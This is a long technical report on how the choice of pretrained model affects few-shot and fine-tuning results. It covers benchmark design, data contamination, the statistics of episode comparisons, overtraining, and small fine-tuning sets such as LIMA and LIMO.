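In FewTrans, a 2026 benchmark by Luo and colleagues, accuracy varied more with the choice of pretrained model than with the method of adapting it. The benchmark has 600 tasks from each of ten datasets, and each task has 2 to 15 classes with at most ten images per class. When Luo and colleagues fully fine-tuned ten pretrained models on these tasks, average accuracy ranged from 68.9 per cent for a ResNet-50 to 85.3 per cent for DINOv2, which was pretrained on 142 million images. When they kept one pretrained model and changed the adaptation method, a linear probe scored 77.2 per cent and every other method scored between 81.0 and 82.3 per cent.

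The fine-tuning method can still strongly affect a particular comparison. On FewTrans's plant-disease tasks, CLIP scored 77.2 per cent when Luo and colleagues fine-tuned its image and text networks together, compared with 85.9 for a masked autoencoder. When they fine-tuned only CLIP's image network, with an ordinary classifier on top, it scored 83.7. Names like "cedar apple rust leaf" were rare in CLIP's training captions, so its text network was a handicap on these tasks. The lower score alone would make CLIP's image network look worse than it is.

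### Does ImageNet accuracy predict few-shot accuracy?

Running hundreds of episodes is slow, so it would be convenient if a model's published ImageNet accuracy predicted its few-shot accuracy. Early evidence suggested that it did. *An empirical study of pretrained representations for few-shot classification* (Ramalho, Sousbie and Peluchetti, 2019) compared seven pretrained networks on 14 datasets and found that on natural photographs the better ImageNet classifiers were also better with few examples. Networks pretrained with labels beat the one pretrained without them. But each score was an average over only 25 episodes.

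In 2023, Luo and colleagues tested many more models and reached a different conclusion. Among 36 networks pretrained with ImageNet labels, higher ImageNet accuracy was associated with higher few-shot accuracy only up to about 77 per cent, the level of the best networks of 2017. Above that level, few-shot accuracy fell on aircraft, birds, textures, fungi and flowers. Among 32 self-supervised networks, the relation was strong and positive throughout. The best of these classified only 77 per cent of ImageNet correctly, yet its few-shot average of over 83 per cent beat all 36 networks pretrained with labels.

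These results come from a nearest-prototype classifier on frozen features. Full fine-tuning seems to shrink the differences between models. In FewTrans, five of the six models pretrained on the standard ImageNet, some with labels and some without, scored between 77.4 and 78.0 per cent, and only the old ResNet-50 scored far lower. The two studies tested different sets of models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

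Different pretraining data also help most in few-shot tests on new classes. In the 2023 experiments, few-shot error fell as a power law with the number of classes in the pretraining set, while adding more images of each class soon stopped helping. Recognising a new plant disease from one image of a leaf seems to depend on having learned many distinctions, and more photographs of the same dog breed teach few new ones. On Omniglot and on a set of skin-lesion images, more ImageNet data eventually made results worse.

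### Labels that the shot count leaves out

A "32-shot" result may rest on thousands of labelled examples if the researchers used them to choose the learning rate or the wording of the prompt. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, call that tuned few-shot learning. They reserve the name true few-shot learning for cases in which the few examples are all there is, for choosing settings as well as for training. (Episode benchmarks like miniImageNet are a separate case, because researchers can choose settings on tasks from other classes.)

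They measured what the hidden examples are worth for in-context learning. Nine language models, from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, had to complete facts such as a person's place of birth after seeing five examples. For each of 41 kinds of fact there were about 12 candidate prompts. The researchers let the five examples choose the prompt by cross-validation, in which the model predicts each example in turn from the other four. The prompts chosen this way scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt, and closed only 20 to 40 per cent of the distance between an average prompt and the best. For the largest model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for a random pick. Going from 5 to 40 examples did not clearly help. (The best prompt's score is probably a little flattering, since Perez and colleagues seem to have picked it on the same test examples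 that they scored.)

Fine-tuning had the same problem. ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on SuperGLUE, had relied on validation examples to choose how long to train and how many words to mask. Perez and colleagues tried 16 combinations of these two settings on sets of 32 examples:

| How the settings were chosen | Average SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|
| Best of the 16 on validation examples | 77.2 |
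| Average of the 16 | 73.9 |
| Minimum description length on the 32 examples | 73.4 |
| Cross-validation on the 32 examples | 73.0 |
| Worst of the 16 | 69.4 |

Choosing with the 32 examples was no better than choosing at random, and it put ADAPET behind the two older methods that it had overtaken. A preliminary analysis suggested that beating a random choice would take several thousand examples. Perez and colleagues found that a smaller language model with a prompt chosen on held-out data often beat a larger one whose prompt was chosen using the five examples. The worse pretrained model can therefore win a comparison if only one research group tunes on held-out data.

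"Zero-shot" results can also depend on labelled data. Perez and colleagues noticed from CLIP's published code that its developers had tuned the ImageNet prompts on the 1.28 million labelled training images, which raised accuracy by about 5 points.

A little extra labelled data can reverse the conclusion of a few-shot test. Hu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning*, trained a network on eight image collections and tested it on new classes from these and two others. Without fine-tuning on the support sets, it scored 78.4 per cent on average. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate lowered that to 76.1 or 74.6, depending on the rate. When they used five extra labelled tasks from each collection to choose its learning rate, fine-tuning raised the score to 83.1. Labelling five tasks is reasonable in a practical project, but readers cannot tell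 from the shot count that the extra data were used.

Luo and colleagues propose a way round the choice for FewTrans. The best settings varied even between ten one-shot tasks drawn from the same satellite dataset, with the best learning rate for the pretrained layers differing by a factor of 25. One example per class also leaves nothing to split for cross-validation. So they fine-tune the model once with each setting in a grid and average the resulting class scores:

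*S*(*x*) = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *g*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*)

Here *g*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) is the list of class scores for image *x* from the model fine-tuned with setting *i*, and *N* is the number of settings. The centre of the grid comes from a separate dataset. On one-shot satellite tasks, nine settings scored between 42.5 and 71.0 per cent, with a mean of 60.0, while averaging their class scores gave 70.2. The combined prediction takes nine times as much computing as a single setting and needs a grid that contains some good settings, but it needs no extra labels from the target task.

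### Test items in the pretraining data

The pretraining data may also include the test data. MiniImageNet is drawn entirely from ImageNet, so a network pretrained on all of ImageNet has already trained on MiniImageNet's test classes, and perhaps on the same images. Hu and colleagues accept this overlap as almost unavoidable with large pretraining sets. They argue that it doesn't undermine a test of how quickly a model can build a classifier from a few labels. They also argue that it explains little of their results, since CLIP did about as well after pretraining on a different collection.

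Their scores show a larger effect when the pretraining included labels. They compared two small vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet, DINO without labels and DeiT with them. On miniImageNet, DINO scored 98.0 per cent and DeiT 99.4, so DeiT made 70 per cent fewer errors. On CIFAR-FS, a benchmark drawn from a different image collection, DINO scored 92.5 and DeiT 93.6, so DeiT made only 15 per cent fewer. The most likely reason for DeiT's larger advantage on miniImageNet is that it had learned the names of the test categories in pretraining. Both models also score too high on miniImageNet for it to be useful for comparing them.

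Contamination is harder to see in language models, whose pretraining text often comes from the same web on which researchers publish their tests. It could also imitate the pattern that this report is about. Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share *c* of the test items and gets the rest right with accuracy *a*. Its score is

*a* + *c*(1 − *a*)

If *c* is 10 per cent, a model with a true accuracy of 60 per cent after a few examples scores 64. After fine-tuning on plentiful data, with a true accuracy of 95 per cent, it scores 95.5. An equally good model that had never met the test would trail by 4 points with few labels and by half a point with many. The gap would seem to wash out, although the two never differed in anything but memory. (This assumes that the model still remembers the answers after fine-tuning.)

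The safest remedy is to remove the test items from the data before pretraining. *A Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark to Compare Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches* (Dumoulin, Houlsby and colleagues) allows any pretraining data whose images do not overlap with the test images, and it removes ImageNet from the test tasks because so many models start from it. For a model that already exists, a tester can search its pretraining data for the test items or use new items written after the data were collected. Hernandez and colleagues, worried about Python in their web text, added a known amount of Python and measured how much the result changed.

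### How many draws does a comparison need?

A different set of five leaves gives a different score. In FewTrans, the 95 per cent interval for a small DINOv2 model's score on a single one-shot satellite task ran from under 50 to over 80 per cent. Papers often hide this spread by reporting the error of the average, which shrinks as episodes are added, and omitting the standard deviation of the scores. Dhillon and colleagues acknowledge both points. Their fine-tuning result on miniImageNet with five examples per class had a margin of 0.49 points over 1,000 episodes, which implies a standard deviation of 0.49 × √1,000 / 1.96, or about 8 points.

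Some of those 8 points come from the small query set. The measured accuracy of a model that is right 78 per cent of the time would vary by about 4.8 points on 75 photographs just because of which query photographs were drawn, and this accounts for roughly a third of the variance. Where labelled test images exist, larger query sets reduce that part with little extra effort. The rest comes from which classes and support images the program draws and from the randomness of training.

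Suppose then that accuracy has a standard deviation *s* of 8 points across draws, and that one pretrained model is truly 3 points better than another. With *n* independent draws for each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

*s* × √(2/*n*)

A difference is significant at the usual 5 per cent level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Setting 1.96 × 8 × √(2/*n*) equal to 3 gives *n* ≈ 55.

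| Draws per model | Smallest significant difference | Chance that the worse model scores higher | Chance of a significant lead for the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2 points | 40% | 5% |
| 5 | 9.9 points | 28% | 9% |
| 55 | 3.0 points | 2.5% | 50% |
| 112 | 2.1 points | 0.3% | 80% |

If the true gap is exactly 3 points, the gap measured with 55 draws will fall short of the threshold half the time. A researcher who wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point gap needs about 112 draws. The same chance of detecting a 1-point gap requires about 1,000.

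*FLEX* (Bragg, Cohan and colleagues, 2021) lists six earlier few-shot evaluations of language models, five of which used between 1 and 10 test episodes. Its own benchmark has 90. In related work, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) investigated why BERT runs that differed only in their random seed could give very different results when fine-tuning data were scarce. They attributed this to the optimiser's biased gradient estimates, top layers that transferred poorly, and training schedules that were too short.

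Choosing settings using the few training examples adds noise to the results. Across four training sets of 32 examples, the standard deviation of ADAPET's accuracy on RTE was 1.8 points with the best settings and 7.0 points with settings chosen by cross-validation.

Bragg and colleagues recommend giving every model the same episodes, which greatly reduces the number needed for a comparison. A hard episode, with two nearly identical diseases and a blurred support photograph, lowers both models' scores, so the difference between them varies less than either score. If the two scores have a correlation of *ρ*, the number of episodes needed is multiplied by 1 − *ρ*. With a correlation of 0.75, 28 shared episodes would give the same precision as 112 separate ones. FewTrans tests its models on the same 6,000 tasks, and a paired test over them could detect a difference of 0.85 points between full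 fine-tuning and LoRA. The shared tasks are also a reason to be careful with the near tie between five of its ImageNet models. The best and worst of those five differ by 0.6 points, which is less than the margin of error on either score, but that margin is the wrong one for comparing scores on the same tasks.

All these draws test one copy of each pretrained model. If the claim is about a kind of pretraining, variation between copies matters too, and testing more episodes cannot reveal it. Riazhskykh and colleagues, for example, found that pretraining on brackets helped in some runs and hurt in others.

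### A protocol for comparing two pretrained models

The following test would show the grower whether pretraining on farm photographs is worth paying for, and most of it also applies to text.

1. **Use several numbers of shots.** The grower might use 1, 5, 20 and 100 leaves per disease and then the full set, because models can change places as labels accumulate. The same runs show how many labels each model needs to reach a target accuracy. Luo and colleagues recommended in 2023 that researchers also vary the number of classes and the distance from the pretraining data. Their reason was that "few-shot" covers support sets of 5 images in miniImageNet and of several hundred in Meta-Dataset, and fine-tuning gains more on the larger ones.

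2. **Repeat the draws, and share them between models.** A short pilot gives the standard deviation of the difference, and from that the number of draws. The cost is manageable: Luo and colleagues report about 13 hours on a single graphics card for full fine-tuning on 600 FewTrans tasks. The grower should report the standard deviation as well as the average, and test on as many query photographs as possible.

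3. **Fix the rule for choosing settings before seeing any test result.** Either the settings come from a different dataset, such as another crop, or the grower averages predictions over a grid. Perez and colleagues would count every labelled example that influenced any choice as part of the number of shots. They also ask researchers to list all the settings they tried and to avoid settings that someone else tuned on the same benchmark. Both pretrained models should get the same number of attempts.

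4. **Report a linear probe on the frozen network and full fine-tuning side by side.** If the farm model leads with the probe and the lead disappears after fine-tuning, the leaves have supplied what general pretraining lacked.

5. **Include networks trained from scratch, and choose them fairly.** As with the EEG recordings, a network of the same design can be too weak a baseline. With no pretraining beyond miniImageNet's own 64 training classes, Hu and colleagues' small vision transformer scored 49.1 per cent on 5-way 5-shot tasks, and ImageNet pretraining raised it to 98.0. A ResNet-18 with no such pretraining scored 73.7. Measured against the transformer, pretraining added 49 points; measured against the best network that the grower could have trained without it, the gain was about 24. Part of that gain is contamination as well, since the ImageNet photographs included the test classes.

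6. **State what the pretraining data had in common with the test.** The grower should search for duplicate photographs and say whether the farm pictures included the same diseases, the same crops or only the same kind of field. A farm model that has already seen the test diseases may still be the right one to buy, but its few-shot score says little about how it would cope with a new disease.

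## Which effects of pretraining survive large amounts of fine-tuning?

With plenty of labels and full fine-tuning, pretrained models usually perform similarly on the fine-tuning task. Some effects of pretraining last much longer. Sometimes this is because fine-tuning never moves the weights out of the region where pretraining left them. More often, it is because the fine-tuning data have little bearing on what the test measures.

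### Ten million handwritten digits

*Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010) is the classic evidence that the effects of pretraining can survive large amounts of fine-tuning. The researchers trained networks on InfiniteMNIST, which provides a practically endless supply of labelled images by randomly bending and stretching the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection. Some networks started from random weights and trained on 10 million labelled digits. The others spent 2.5 million steps on digits without labels and then 7.5 million on labelled ones. In pretraining, each layer in turn learned the regularities of its input. Denoising autoencoders did this by restoring values that the researchers had blanked out, while deep belief networks built a probability model of the input.

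Each network was tested on every digit before training on it. The pretrained networks made fewer errors with one hidden layer and with three, and their lead did not shrink as they trained on more digits. With three layers, the denoising version also made fewer errors than the deep belief network, so the difference between these two kinds of pretraining persisted too.

A Bayesian prior would lose its influence as data accumulated, but the effect of pretraining lasted. Erhan and colleagues also tried ordinary penalties on large weights, which do act like priors, and found that the best penalty on the endless stream was zero. They attribute the lasting effect of pretraining to optimisation. The networks used sigmoid units, whose output flattens out for large inputs. As training enlarges the weights, the network becomes more non-linear and the error surface grows more rugged. Small gradient steps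 can then no longer reach distant solutions, so what the network sees early has an outsized influence.

One experiment replaced a single block of a million digits in the training stream at a time, with ten different replacements for each block, and measured how much the finished network's outputs varied. Changes to the early digits affected the outputs more than most later changes did, though the last block also had a large effect because a constant learning rate favours recent examples. Pretraining reduced the variation. The pretrained network's first-layer features also looked much the same after training on 7.5 million labelled digits as before.

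Later training methods have removed much of this difficulty. Erhan and colleagues could not train networks with five hidden layers from random weights. People now routinely train image networks with dozens of layers from scratch, helped by ReLUs, better-scaled starting weights and normalisation between layers. The closest modern tests also gave different results from the 2010 experiment. Newell and Deng found that the value of self-supervised pretraining fell towards zero as labels accumulated, and He, Girshick and Dollár's detectors trained from random weights caught up with pretrained ones. The 2010 experiment also used a single random seed, and its pretraining digits came from the same source as the task's digits, which favours pretraining.

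The result shows that a starting point can matter indefinitely if the optimiser cannot move away from it, but it does not show that pretraining generally beats training from scratch when labels are unlimited. Ossification, if it is real, is a harmful case of the same inability to move away from the starting point.

### Inputs that fine-tuning never covers

Fine-tuning minimises the average loss on the task's own examples, so its effects on other inputs are incidental and could be good or bad. The grower's 50,000 bench photographs, for instance, put almost no constraint on how the model behaves on leaves against wet soil.

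Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, measured this side effect with a benchmark called ImageNet-RIB. It uses eight collections of pictures that show ImageNet's categories in unusual ways, such as sketches, cartoons and artificially corrupted photographs. The researchers fine-tune a model on one collection, test it on the other seven, and repeat this for each of the eight. For fine-tuning on collection *i*, the score is

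*RI*<sub>*i*</sub> = (1/7) Σ<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> (*A*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>(*j*)</sup> − *A*<sub>pre</sub><sup>(*j*)</sup>)

Here *A*<sub>pre</sub><sup>(*j*)</sup> is the accuracy on collection *j* before fine-tuning and *A*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>(*j*)</sup> is the accuracy afterwards. A negative score means fine-tuning on one collection reduced accuracy on the others.

One study compared vision transformers of the same design, all of which had also been trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs before the test. A model pretrained only on ImageNet had an average score of +1.3 points, while one pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K had −5.5. Two CLIP models, pretrained on OpenAI's 400 million pictures and LAION's 2 billion, had −38.0 and −38.1.

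A separate experiment fine-tuned the models on ImageNet's validation photographs, 50 for each category. The table shows accuracy on those photographs after fine-tuning, and accuracy on two other sets before and after it. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected to resemble the originals, and ImageNet-R contains drawings and other renditions.

| Pretraining pictures | Fine-tuning photographs | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R |
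|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K, 14 million | 99.9 | 74.0 → 70.6 | 56.8 → 54.1 |
| OpenAI, 400 million | 99.9 | 75.7 → 59.9 | 65.9 → 34.9 |
| LAION, 2 billion | 99.9 | 75.6 → 59.4 | 68.8 → 36.3 |

After fine-tuning, all three models score 99.9 per cent on the photographs they trained on. This is weak evidence that the models converged, because it shows only that each could fit those images. Their scores differ by up to 19 points on renditions and by 11 points on ImageNet-V2, the closest of these tests to an ordinary held-out test. The ImageNet-21K model was the worst of the three on renditions before fine-tuning and the best afterwards.

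Models pretrained on more data seem to lose more accuracy in fine-tuning, even when the method stays the same. Among CLIP models of one design that had not trained on ImageNet's labels, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on unfamiliar pictures by an average of 7.3 points after pretraining on 100 million LAION pictures, 23.8 after 400 million and 33.0 after 2 billion. The model with the least pretraining therefore ended up the most accurate on unfamiliar pictures, at about 31 per cent compared with 16 for the one with the most. Fine-tuning on photographs of 196 types of car caused larger losses. The 2-billion-picture model's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 66.6 per cent to 6.8, and the 100-million-picture model's from 52.5 to 43.9.

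Much of this collapse comes from how Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned. When they switched the optimiser to AdamW and used a learning rate a hundred times lower, the LAION model's average score improved from −38.1 to −4.8. The two CLIP models were still the least robust among models of the same design, but by a far smaller margin. Training only the final layer gave a score of −2.0 but somewhat reduced accuracy on the new task. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning also recovered part of the loss.

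The small fine-tuning sets are the other reason for caution. When the researchers fine-tuned the LAION model on subsets of ImageNet's training photographs, its performance on unfamiliar images fell most with the smallest subsets. More fine-tuning data therefore help on unfamiliar images too, at least when the data are as varied as ImageNet. The researchers tested only one pretrained model, so the test doesn't show whether the performance of two models on unfamiliar images would converge as the fine-tuning set grows.

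### Traces of particular documents

Language models usually go through post-training, a mixture of supervised and reinforcement learning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training rewards good answers and does not target most of the pretraining data, so traces of that data may remain in the model.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measured such traces in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with a billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute pretrained it on 4 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion with a falling learning rate, and published the exact order of those 50 billion tokens. Banaei and colleagues repeated that last stage from the same starting weights but replaced some of the data with chosen documents, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from question-and-answer sites.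 They sorted the candidate documents into 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to insert. The institute's own model, which was not trained on the inserted documents, served as the control.

For a document *d*, let *L*(*d*) be the average log-probability that a model gives to its tokens. The gain is

*τ*(*d*) = *L*<sub>treated</sub>(*d*) − *L*<sub>control</sub>(*d*)

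and the trace is the average difference in gain between the inserted documents and their held-out partners. Subtracting the partner's gain removes whatever the model learned about that kind of text in general. For 4,832 pairs of documents new to the model, a single exposure left a trace of 0.0221, which means that the model gave each token about 2.2 per cent more probability.

Banaei and colleagues then ran the institute's full post-training recipe on both models, using the same data and random seeds. The last column of the table gives the probability that a randomly chosen inserted document has a higher gain than a randomly chosen held-out one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

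| Stage | Training data | Trace | Share left | Chance of ranking correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | | 0.0221 | 100% | 0.767 |
| Supervised examples | 861,812, seen twice | 0.0155 | 70% | 0.731 |
| Preferences between two answers | 371,767 pairs | 0.0199 | 90% | 0.708 |
| Reinforcement learning, mathematics and instructions | 29,689 prompts | 0.0196 | 89% | 0.700 |
| Reinforcement learning, mathematics only | 7,499 prompts | 0.0196 | 89% | 0.697 |

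Nine-tenths of the average trace survived. Supervised training shrank it, and preference training restored most of the loss. The last column kept falling because the spread between documents also grew. Post-training also partly changed which documents carried the trace, and the correlation between a pair's result before and after the whole recipe was only 0.32.

Further pretraining erased much more of the trace. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 steps of the 50-billion-token stage kept at most 21 per cent of their peak trace by its end. The average document kept 39 per cent after another 4,000 to 6,000 steps, or roughly 8 to 13 billion tokens. Supervised post-training used at most 7 billion tokens, probably far fewer since most examples are short, and its learning rate started at less than half that of the pretraining stage. The trace may therefore have survived because there was so little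 post-training, or because the post-training text was so different from the inserted documents. Its survival does not show that what a model learns in pretraining is especially hard to erase.

The trace is also weak. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of unseen documents, a test based on it identified only 3.8 per cent of the inserted ones. The trace grew almost in proportion to the number of times a document was repeated, up to 32 copies. Papers that neither model had trained on also became more probable, by 0.042 per token on average, because most of the inserted text came from similar papers. Pretraining on one kind of text therefore changes how a model handles other text of that kind.

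If a laboratory fine-tunes a model only on a small specialised collection, the model may soon start to memorise it. The same text can be repeated more times if it is a small part of the pretraining data, because the general text around it discourages memorising. Only those with the resources to pretrain a model have this option.

Earlier work on behaviour also suggests that some effects of pretraining survive. Banaei and colleagues cite findings that, after post-training, chat models can still reproduce memorised pretraining text and can still be affected by text planted to corrupt them. These effects matter more to users than a 2 per cent change in probability.

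### When longer pretraining makes a worse assistant

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found cases in which a model with more pretraining performed worse after fine-tuning than one with less. More pretraining generally makes a better base model, so if fine-tuning simply erased the effects of pretraining, the model with more of it should at worst tie. They took copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions, using the learning rate that worked best for that copy on the instruction task.

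Before fine-tuning, the copies improved steadily with more pretraining. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also scored about 2 per cent worse on standard reasoning and question-answering tests, about the same as a copy pretrained on half as much text. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

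The effect did not appear in every case. When the same copies were fine-tuned to answer questions about images, performance on that task kept improving with more pretraining, although scores on some of the general tests fell. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no overtraining with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

OLMo-1B's learning rate fell throughout pretraining, so the later copies differed from the earlier ones in learning rate as well as in the amount of text they were trained on. To separate the two effects, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models, of 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens and let the learning rate fall to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining, and past a certain point the extra damage outweighed the gains from additional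 pretraining. Fine-tuning showed a similar pattern. After fine-tuning on mathematics, code and two classification tasks, performance on ordinary web text eventually worsened as pretraining grew longer, even with the best learning rate for each task.

They explain the noise result with a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its pretraining task one at a time, from the largest to the smallest. Let *σ*<sub>*n*</sub> be the size of the *n*th feature, *d* the number of inputs and *γ* the size of the noise. With the two layers on the same scale, learning the *n*th feature changes the expected error after noise by

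(2*dγ*² − *σ*<sub>*n*</sub>) × *σ*<sub>*n*</sub>

Learning the new feature removes an error of *σ*<sub>*n*</sub>², but noise in the weights then adds an error of 2*dγ*²*σ*<sub>*n*</sub>. Suppose *d* is 100 and *γ* is 0.05, so that 2*dγ*² is 0.5. Learning a feature of size 2 lowers the error by 3, while learning one of size 0.3 raises it by 0.06. Small features are therefore worth learning only if the weights are not disturbed afterwards.

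Despite the paper's title, overtrained models change too easily during fine-tuning and lose earlier abilities as they do. Overtraining is therefore close to the opposite of ossification, in which pretraining makes a model resist change.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the main cause of catastrophic overtraining is the falling learning rate, rather than the number of tokens alone. Their argument rests on sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their current values. In one dimension, with loss ½*sw*², sharpness *s* and learning rate *η*, a gradient step turns *w* into (1 − *ηs*)*w*. If *s* exceeds 2/*η*, the steps overshoot by growing amounts, so training cannot settle anywhere sharper than that. Lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the limit from 200 to 2,000,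 so the weights can settle in much sharper places, where an ordinary fine-tuning step does more damage.

They estimated sharpness by adding noise to saved copies of five language models and measuring how much the predictions changed. In two of the models, the learning rate was constant for most of pretraining and fell near the end. Their sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant, even as the token count grew, and then rose quickly. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

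This fits the OLMo-1B results well, but Springer and colleagues' small models are harder to explain. The learning rate fell to zero in all of them, yet the longer runs were still more fragile, possibly because they spent more steps at low rates and so had more time to reach sharp regions. Rofin and colleagues also describe their evidence as correlational, and most of their models had only 1 to 3 billion parameters.

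Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters on the same conversations at different learning rates, and compared runs that had reached the same training loss. The runs with higher learning rates scored lower on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had moved further from the original model's. Each model's runs also started from the same weights, so these differences came from the path that fine-tuning took. Rofin and colleagues therefore recommend the lowest learning rate that does not hurt performance on the task.

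### Which scores should converge

When fine-tuning data are plentiful and all the weights can adapt, two pretrained models should perform about equally well on new examples from the same source as those data. There are exceptions, since the two copies of OLMo-1B performed differently on the instruction task itself.

There is no similar reason for models to converge on other kinds of input, on the probability they give to pretraining documents, or on general abilities that the new task does not use, because the fine-tuning loss has no term for any of these. Differences between models can persist, as they did for the document traces, or grow, as they did for the ImageNet-R scores of some pairs of models. More fine-tuning on the same narrow data won't necessarily help, and may do harm if it moves the weights a long way.

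If two fine-tuned models perform equally well on bench photographs, a grower should therefore compare them on field photographs before choosing one. If the model must also keep recognising things that are not in the leaf collection, such as insects or weeds, the grower should test how well it recognises them before and after fine-tuning.

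## Why can a thousand examples be enough to adapt a large language model?

Laboratories that build assistants rely on most of what a model learned in pretraining to survive post-training. Some researchers go further and argue that post-training adds little beyond a way of answering. If they are right, a small set of examples should be enough to adapt a language model, and the result should depend heavily on which pretrained model is used.

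### A thousand good answers

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment (training it to respond as users want) only teaches it which style and format to use. To test this, they fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's 65-billion-parameter language model, on 1,000 prompts with good answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. They took 750 of these examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote or adapted the other 250.

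On 300 new prompts, human judges rated the model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better 43 per cent of the time. The judges also tended to prefer its answers to those from the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 automatically generated examples. The 1,000 examples included no conversations with several turns. Adding 30 such conversations raised the share of excellent replies in live chats from 45 to 76 per cent. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that so few could only have brought out an ability the model already had.

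Human preference is a poor test of ability, though. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA copy was right 14.7 per cent of the time and the GSM8K copy 46.5 per cent. Yet GPT-4o, using the judging instructions from the LIMA study, rated the LIMA copy's answers better on 84 per cent of the problems and the GSM8K copy's better on fewer than 1 per cent.

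### The same examples on a weaker model

Problems with one right answer avoid this trouble, and two studies used them to test whether a small set of examples could bring out reasoning as well as style. Both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on solutions in which a stronger model thinks at length, checks its steps and changes its approach. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) searched tens of millions of problems for ones that a strong reasoning model solved in only 1 to 3 of 32 attempts, then kept the 800 whose solutions scored highest on a rule-based measure of careful reasoning. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) chose 1,000 of 59,000 questions for quality, difficulty and variety, with solutions written by Google's Gemini.

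The table gives scores on AIME 2024, 30 hard problems from an American school competition, and on MATH-500, a set of 500 mostly easier ones.

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, in the LIMO tests | 0 | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| LIMO | 800 | 63.3 | 95.6 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2 | 80.6 |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5 | 59.2 |
| None, in the s1 tests | 0 | 26.7 | 84.0 |
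| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 |
| The pool from which s1 came | 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 |

The two groups' scores for the same unmodified model on the same 30 problems differ by 10 points, so small differences in the AIME column mean little. The 3.3 points that s1 gained from 59 times as much data are equivalent to one problem. But the gains from 800 and 1,000 examples are far too large to be noise. Qwen2.5's pretraining data might also have included the AIME 2024 problems, since the competition took place before Alibaba released the model. GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), the project's code page, reports that an earlier version trained on 817 examples scored 44.6 on the 2025 competition, whose problems are newer than the model.

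Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5 was exposed to large amounts of reasoning in pretraining and that fine-tuning merely activated it. Their own grading supports this. Only 54 per cent of the 1,000 solutions were correct, so the model probably learned more from how the solutions were written than from their mathematics.

Each main result used a single pretrained model, so neither shows that pretraining was responsible. Ye and colleagues therefore used the same 800 examples to fine-tune Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same architecture whose pretraining data contained lower-quality mathematics and code. It scored 9.2 on AIME and 65.2 on MATH-500, 54 and 30 points below the newer model. Model size also mattered. When trained on the same examples, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters scored 2.5 on AIME and one with 72 billion scored 68.3.

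The comparison between the two generations of Qwen does not cleanly isolate the effect of pretraining, because both models had already been through post-training before they were fine-tuned on the 800 examples. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes Qwen2.5's post-training, which included more than a million supervised examples, some of them mathematical, followed by several rounds of reinforcement learning.

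Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, removed this problem by starting from base models, which have had no post-training. They gave three base models the same 20,480 mathematics problems with long reasoning. In separate runs, they used the same problems with the reasoning cut out, leaving a short worked answer, and long reasoning about Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. These are the scores on AIME 2024:

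| Base model | Before | Long reasoning, mathematics | Short answers, mathematics | Long reasoning, Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 14.7 | 66.0 | 17.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 12.0 | 47.7 | 13.3 | 26.0 |
| InternLM2.5, 20 billion | 1.7 | 16.7 | 5.0 | 2.3 |

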